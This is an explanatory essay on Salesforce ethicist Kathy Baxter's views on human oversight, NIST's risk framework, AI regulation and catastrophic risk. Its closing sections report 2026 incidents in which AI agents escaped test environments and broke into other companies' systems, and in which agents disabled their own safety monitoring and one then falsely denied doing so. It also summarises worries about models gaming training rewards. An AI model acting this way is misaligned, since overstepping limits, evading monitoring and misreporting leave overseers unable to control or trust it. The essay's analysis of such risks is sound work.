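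Lawmakers often prefer to require a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve what the AI does. European data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as hiring or firing. Baxter told Fiddler AI that a human decision is meaningless if the person cannot tell whether the AI's recommendation is accurate and fair. Such a reviewer is "just a rubber stamp", and the company follows the wording of the law without serving its purpose.

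Her remedy is to give people information they can use. A recruiter learns little from a technical account of what happens inside a model. It helps much more to know that the model is less likely to recommend people of a certain sex or race for the job.

Salesforce calls its approach "human at the helm" and uses what it calls "mindful friction", deliberate pauses where a person has to approve a sensitive action, consider alternatives or look at an unusual result. Baxter's point about rubber stamps suggests that a pause will not help much unless the reviewer has the time and knowledge to refuse, and someone who approves two hundred actions a day may well stop reading them. Salesforce itself lists automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, as a risk of agents.

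Human review can be weak in practice, including in two of Salesforce's products. One summarises students' records for advisers, who can correct its mistakes. But they have hundreds of students and back-to-back appointments, and they need the tool because they have little time to read the records.

The sales agent has a similar problem, because it apparently sends its delayed emails even if no manager has read them. Suppose it writes 1,000 emails a day and 20 of them are bad. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to read them all. If the manager reads a random 50, they will catch one bad email on average, and the other 19 will go out.

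There is probably more work to oversee now than when Salesforce published its review of this agent in February 2025. In an analysis covering February 2025 to April 2026, Salesforce found that businesses that steadily used its agents had nearly tripled the number they had activated.

Salesforce's accounts of the two products do not count the errors that reviewers caught or missed, so they cannot show how much people over-rely on the AI. They do suggest that a company should not make human review its main protection against frequent, small mistakes. The permissions and backstops that Baxter and Schlesinger recommend are better suited to such mistakes because they do not depend on anyone paying attention. Human review makes more sense for a few serious decisions that are hard to undo.

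### The case for smaller models

Baxter told Fiddler AI that companies emit a lot of carbon and use a lot of water every time they train a model or generate content. Goldman and Baxter therefore recommend "right-sized" models. They argue that a smaller, better-trained model sometimes outperforms a larger, less well-trained one. A company that wants to sort complaints, for instance, may not need a model that can also write poetry.

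The guidelines are harder to apply when the larger model is more accurate, because they don't specify how much accuracy a company should give up to save energy. Salesforce promoted its plan to host Claude partly as a way for customers to use the latest frontier models, the most capable ones available. Safety checks also use energy, since the Trust Layer runs another AI model to look for toxic language.

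Salesforce helped develop the AI Energy Score, which measures the energy a model uses when it runs, excluding training. Salesforce also has a benchmark for AI agents that now covers sustainability alongside accuracy, cost, speed and safety. These measures can help a buyer choose the more efficient of two models, but they do not limit total consumption. If a company halves the energy per task while its agents take on three times as many tasks, its energy use rises by 50%. An energy score also doesn't cover water use, which Baxter worries about.

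## What does she want from governments, and which AI risks does she put first?

Baxter's guidelines for generative AI and agents are voluntary, so a company that finds them too expensive can ignore them. She increasingly works with governments on standards and laws. She wants companies to follow a careful process and disclose what they find, and she wants countries to agree on most of the rules. She prioritizes AI risks that people already face, such as biased decisions and invented facts.

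### The NIST framework

Congress ordered NIST, the US standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to TIME, the electrical engineer Elham Tabassi had urged the agency to move from principles to practical guidance, and she led the work until the final version came out in January 2023.

In Tech Brew's *Salesforce’s principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide* (2024), Baxter recalls reading a NIST draft during the public comment period and deciding that it wasn't usable. She told NIST that if a highly motivated expert could not use it, other people had no chance. She says nobody from industry was taking part, so she became the first fellow from outside academia to join the work. NIST had to create a new job code so that she could do it unpaid.

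Baxter says she contributed by asking what a practitioner could do with each part of the framework. She found the final version "significantly more usable" than the draft, but she doesn't say which passages changed because of her, and Tabassi's team deserves most of the credit for the framework. Baxter also sent NIST a lot of feedback on a supplement about generative AI. In July 2024 she expected to spend a third year at NIST, working on a programme for testing AI systems called ARIA, but a Salesforce biography last updated that November describes the fellowship as past.

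The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a clinic wants a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so it can double-book their slots.

- **Govern:** Managers decide who answers for the model, how much risk they will accept and who can switch it off. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** Staff describe the model's purpose and the people it affects. They notice that patients who depend on buses miss more appointments. The clinic would double-book these patients more often, and they would wait longer when they did turn up.
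- **Measure:** Staff test the model. Say it wrongly flags 8% of reliable patients who have cars and 20% of those who don't.
- **Manage:** The clinic decides what to do about the gap. It might send flagged patients a reminder instead of double-booking them, keep watching the figures, and drop the model if the gap remains.

NIST lets each organisation decide whether a gap of twelve percentage points is acceptable, and it does not check whether anyone has followed the framework.

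### Why she prefers rules about process

Baxter likes the framework because it deals with process and doesn't draw a line between good and bad results, though she admits to Fiddler AI that she is biased because she worked on it. If she is right that nobody knows a safe threshold for bias or toxicity, a legislature that wrote one into law would be guessing. Governments also struggle to keep up because the technology changes quickly and companies develop it in secret. She therefore wants officials and companies to work out guidance together. She argues that if every company followed similar steps and published what it found, they could all learn from one another. She does not think companies should treat responsible AI as a way to beat competitors.

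Her remark that a bad process produces a good outcome only by luck is most convincing when serious failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A company that has never tested it still has about a 61% chance of getting through the first 5,000 conversations without an incident, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 50,000. A regulator would learn very little from the early record alone, but might find the problem by asking how the company had tested the chatbot.

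One objection is that a company can follow every step and change nothing. The clinic could identify the risk to bus passengers, measure it, record a decision to accept it, as NIST allows, and go on double-booking them. Baxter answers that a good process makes harm less likely without ruling it out. This is plausible, but she offers no figures comparing companies that follow such a process with companies that do not. Her argument also depends heavily on publication, because outsiders can object to the clinic's decision only if they hear about it, and the framework does not require anyone to publish.

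Another objection is that people cannot manage a risk they have not thought of. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which counts NIST's framework as part of the dominant approach it criticises, argues that such frameworks work only if people can list the risks in advance and causes stay stable enough to predict. AI systems change the behaviour of the people around them, so neither condition can be assumed. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the way governments define and calculate AI risks reproduces existing inequalities. This could happen at the clinic if everyone who drew up the list of risks drove to work. Baxter's usual remedy, a more varied team, would help with the bus problem but not with effects nobody could foresee.

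AI agents make foresight harder still. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a law paper funded by Microsoft, point out that the user of an agent sets its goal but the agent chooses the means. The developer knows how the model tends to fail, and the user knows what it is for, but nobody knows everything relevant. Salesforce is often in the middle of the chain between developer and user, since it builds agents on other companies' models and sells them to businesses that configure them. Reed and colleagues want regulators to cover the whole chain, with duties that reflect what each company knows and controls.

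Baxter has moved some way towards this view. In an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), she writes that earlier work focused on auditing single models, and that oversight of agents has to continue while they run. She wants software to block actions that must never occur, such as leaking personal data, but otherwise leave the agent free to plan. She also wants people to have "kill switches" and a way to undo an agent's actions. She concedes that many organisations lack the staff and logging tools for this. Her approach also still requires someone to decide in advance which actions to forbid.

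### Advising Singapore

Singapore's approach suits Baxter's preference for guidance. She told Tech Brew that the country has chosen to be hands-off on regulation and to give companies plenty of resources for building AI responsibly. In 2024 she was a member of the country's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data and of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that maintains free testing tools. She has since joined the foundation's council.

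AI Verify began as a government project in 2022. A company runs the software on its own model, so it does not have to hand the model to anyone. The technical tests cover three qualities:

- Fairness tests compare the model's error rates for different groups, which is the comparison that the 80% rule in Einstein Discovery leaves out.
- Explainability tests estimate how much each piece of information influenced the model's predictions.
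- Robustness tests alter the input slightly, for example by blurring a photograph, and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

Software cannot test everything, so the company also answers questions and supplies documents on topics such as accountability and human oversight. It then gets a report, which does not include a pass mark or guarantee that the model is safe. The original tools were for predictive AI, and the foundation has since added others for large language models. Officials and engineers in Singapore built all this. Baxter's biographies list her as a member or adviser and do not credit her with any of the tests.

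### Old laws, forced disclosure and a common core

Baxter prefers to focus on process, but she does not want to leave results alone. She told Fiddler AI in early 2024 that existing law covers much of what AI does. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had said that it would pursue a biased hiring decision whether a person or an AI made it, and the Food and Drug Administration already treats some algorithms as medical devices. Such laws partly answer the objection about empty process, because an employer that discriminates is liable even if it completed its risk assessment carefully.

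She expected more laws and wanted each sector's regulators to write them, because specialists in transport, food, medicine or employment know what is fair and safe in their field. She thought general rules were harder to write. They also have to deal with transparency, since a rejected job applicant cannot complain about an AI system without knowing that the employer used one.

Baxter thinks customers can put some pressure on companies by refusing products whose makers won't say where their training data came from. But "it's not sufficient", she says, and sometimes a government has to force companies to give people information. She compares this to calorie counts on menus, which have made her reconsider a salad with 1,200 calories.

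Her later statements are more specific. In July 2024 she told Tech Brew that the United States needed a federal privacy law, because "if you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics". She hoped Congress would pass one that year, but it did not. She called President Biden's executive order on AI a great first step. She also wanted governments to identify the requirements that are much the same everywhere, which she put at around 80% as an illustration, and then list what is unique to each region. A company could then build once to meet the shared requirements and check the regional ones before it entered a new market.

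She was more cautious about SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. She praised its sponsor for being bold but wanted more precise wording, and noted that the bill applied to models above a certain amount of computing power, whereas most regulation is based on what a system is used for. The governor vetoed it that September. In the November 2025 essay, she describes its successor, SB 53, as a promising start, along with the EU's AI Act and a United Nations dialogue on AI. SB 53 fits her wish for disclosure because it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 15 days. She still warns that a "patchwork" of regional rules would hinder innovation, a concern international software companies often raise.

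### What became of the 2023 promises

In September 2023, Salesforce and seven other companies signed voluntary commitments on AI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to develop ways to show users that content is AI-generated.

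A year later, Salesforce published a progress report with an entry under each of the eight promises. Some entries give concrete results. The company had spent more than $18.9 million on rewards for outsiders who found security flaws, and over 350 ethics reviews had produced more than 100 standard safeguards for its products. Other entries do not match the promise. The one on marking AI-generated images describes those ethics reviews and mentions no watermark or label. The commitments concern generative AI, but the entry on public reporting offers model cards for "a number of our predictive AI models". This is a small example of how a company can complete a list of process requirements without fully meeting each one.

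Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions about their commitments, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Salesforce was one of eleven companies that scored 0% for protecting model weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also score zero. The researchers acknowledge that this commitment suits some signatories badly because those companies mostly don't develop models, but Salesforce does develop some of its own.

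The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises. They formally remained in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but companies face no penalty for breaking them.

Baxter told Fiddler AI that she was excited about the plan by the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to bring companies, academics, non-profits and officials together. Salesforce joined the institute's consortium as one of the first members. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that one of its new aims is to secure American dominance of international AI standards, whereas Baxter wants agreement between countries.

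### Salesforce's position in 2026

Salesforce says it supports regulating AI according to the risk of each use, which is close to Baxter's view. Its lobbying shows more clearly what it will accept. Salesforce's *Recommendations for Trilogues Negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, written for the 2026 talks on amending the EU's AI Act, asked for fixed, later deadlines for high-risk systems because the technical standards were not ready. The EU has since adopted fixed deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. The company also wanted a longer grace period for marking AI-generated content, and no duty to register a system in a sensitive area if its maker considers it low-risk.

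Salesforce opposed a European Parliament proposal about customers who put an AI system to a high-risk use. The original provider would have had to give them technical documentation and tell them about the system's known limitations and ways of failing, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. Salesforce argued that the Act already covers information sharing and that the new wording, especially on technical access, would create legal uncertainty. It may be right about the wording, but it was resisting a specific duty to disclose, while Baxter advises corporate buyers to ask about a model's known biases before they buy and says companies sometimes have to be forced to disclose.

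Chief executive Marc Benioff relies more on companies' own sense of responsibility. In an interview with *Fortune* during the company's annual conference in September 2026, he said that "only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab" and that they must hold themselves responsible for safety (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). He declined to say whether governments should regulate them, but suggested that product liability law could hold them to account, as it does carmakers. He also proposed ranking companies by their ethical standards.

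These are Benioff's views, not Baxter's. Both start from the fact that outsiders cannot see how companies build AI, but she concludes that governments should help write the guidance and sometimes compel disclosure. Liability can make companies more careful, but a lawsuit usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and Benioff himself said companies should be responsible before that point. The victim also needs evidence, which is hard to get if only the company knows what happened in its lab.

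### Present harms and the fear of catastrophe

Benioff also dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and Baxter had said something similar more than two years earlier. She told Fiddler AI that she did not believe AGI, an AI as capable as people across most tasks, was coming to kill us. "We know how to do AI safely," she added, provided everyone does the work. Salesforce has no single position on this. In its *Artificial General Intelligence*, two other employees write that such fears are "not unfounded".

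Baxter's main complaint was about who gets heard. She said that women, especially women of colour, had raised the alarm long before Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One was Joy Buolamwini, whose research showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Baxter also named Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" warned about the energy large language models use, the prejudices in their training data, and text so fluent that readers assume the model understands it. Baxter raised similar concerns herself, telling Tech Brew that generative AI has the risks of predictive AI "on steroids", along with invented facts and greater use of carbon and water.

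Her claim that we know how to build AI safely was too strong even then, because she said in the same interview that nobody knows how much bias or toxicity is too much. The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with it. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the Salesforce conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described that attack as a terrifying wake-up call.

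Some of this may fit Baxter's view that the methods exist and people fail to use them. Isolating a test from outside systems is a well-known precaution, and Kelly quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as telling Benioff that companies should improve their practices and invest more in safety. But according to Herrera, Altman also said that companies should pace development so that safety stays ahead of capabilities, which suggests he does not think the methods for the strongest models are ready.

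A case at OpenAI is more troubling for her claim. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that two agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and a company cannot claim to know how to prevent behaviour it cannot explain. Baxter's kill switch is also of little use if an agent can interfere with the monitoring that would alert somebody to press it.

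The incidents are weaker evidence against her forecast, because breaking into another company's systems is far from planning to harm humanity. They still show that capable agents will sometimes cross limits people set.

Some people who build AI fear a catastrophe. Herrera reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned over such worries. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and later led AI safety work at the institute Baxter had welcomed, considers an AI takeover a serious risk. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to get high scores without helping. That would also be a problem for Baxter's methods, because such a model could pass the tests she relies on.

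Neither forecast is a measurement, but Christiano at least gives a mechanism that researchers can look for. Baxter gave no argument for hers, and she was speaking in early 2024 about much weaker systems. In her November 2025 essay, she takes the dangers of autonomous agents more seriously but doesn't mention extinction. Her concern there is still for people whom an agent might wrongly refuse credit or housing, or expose to the police.
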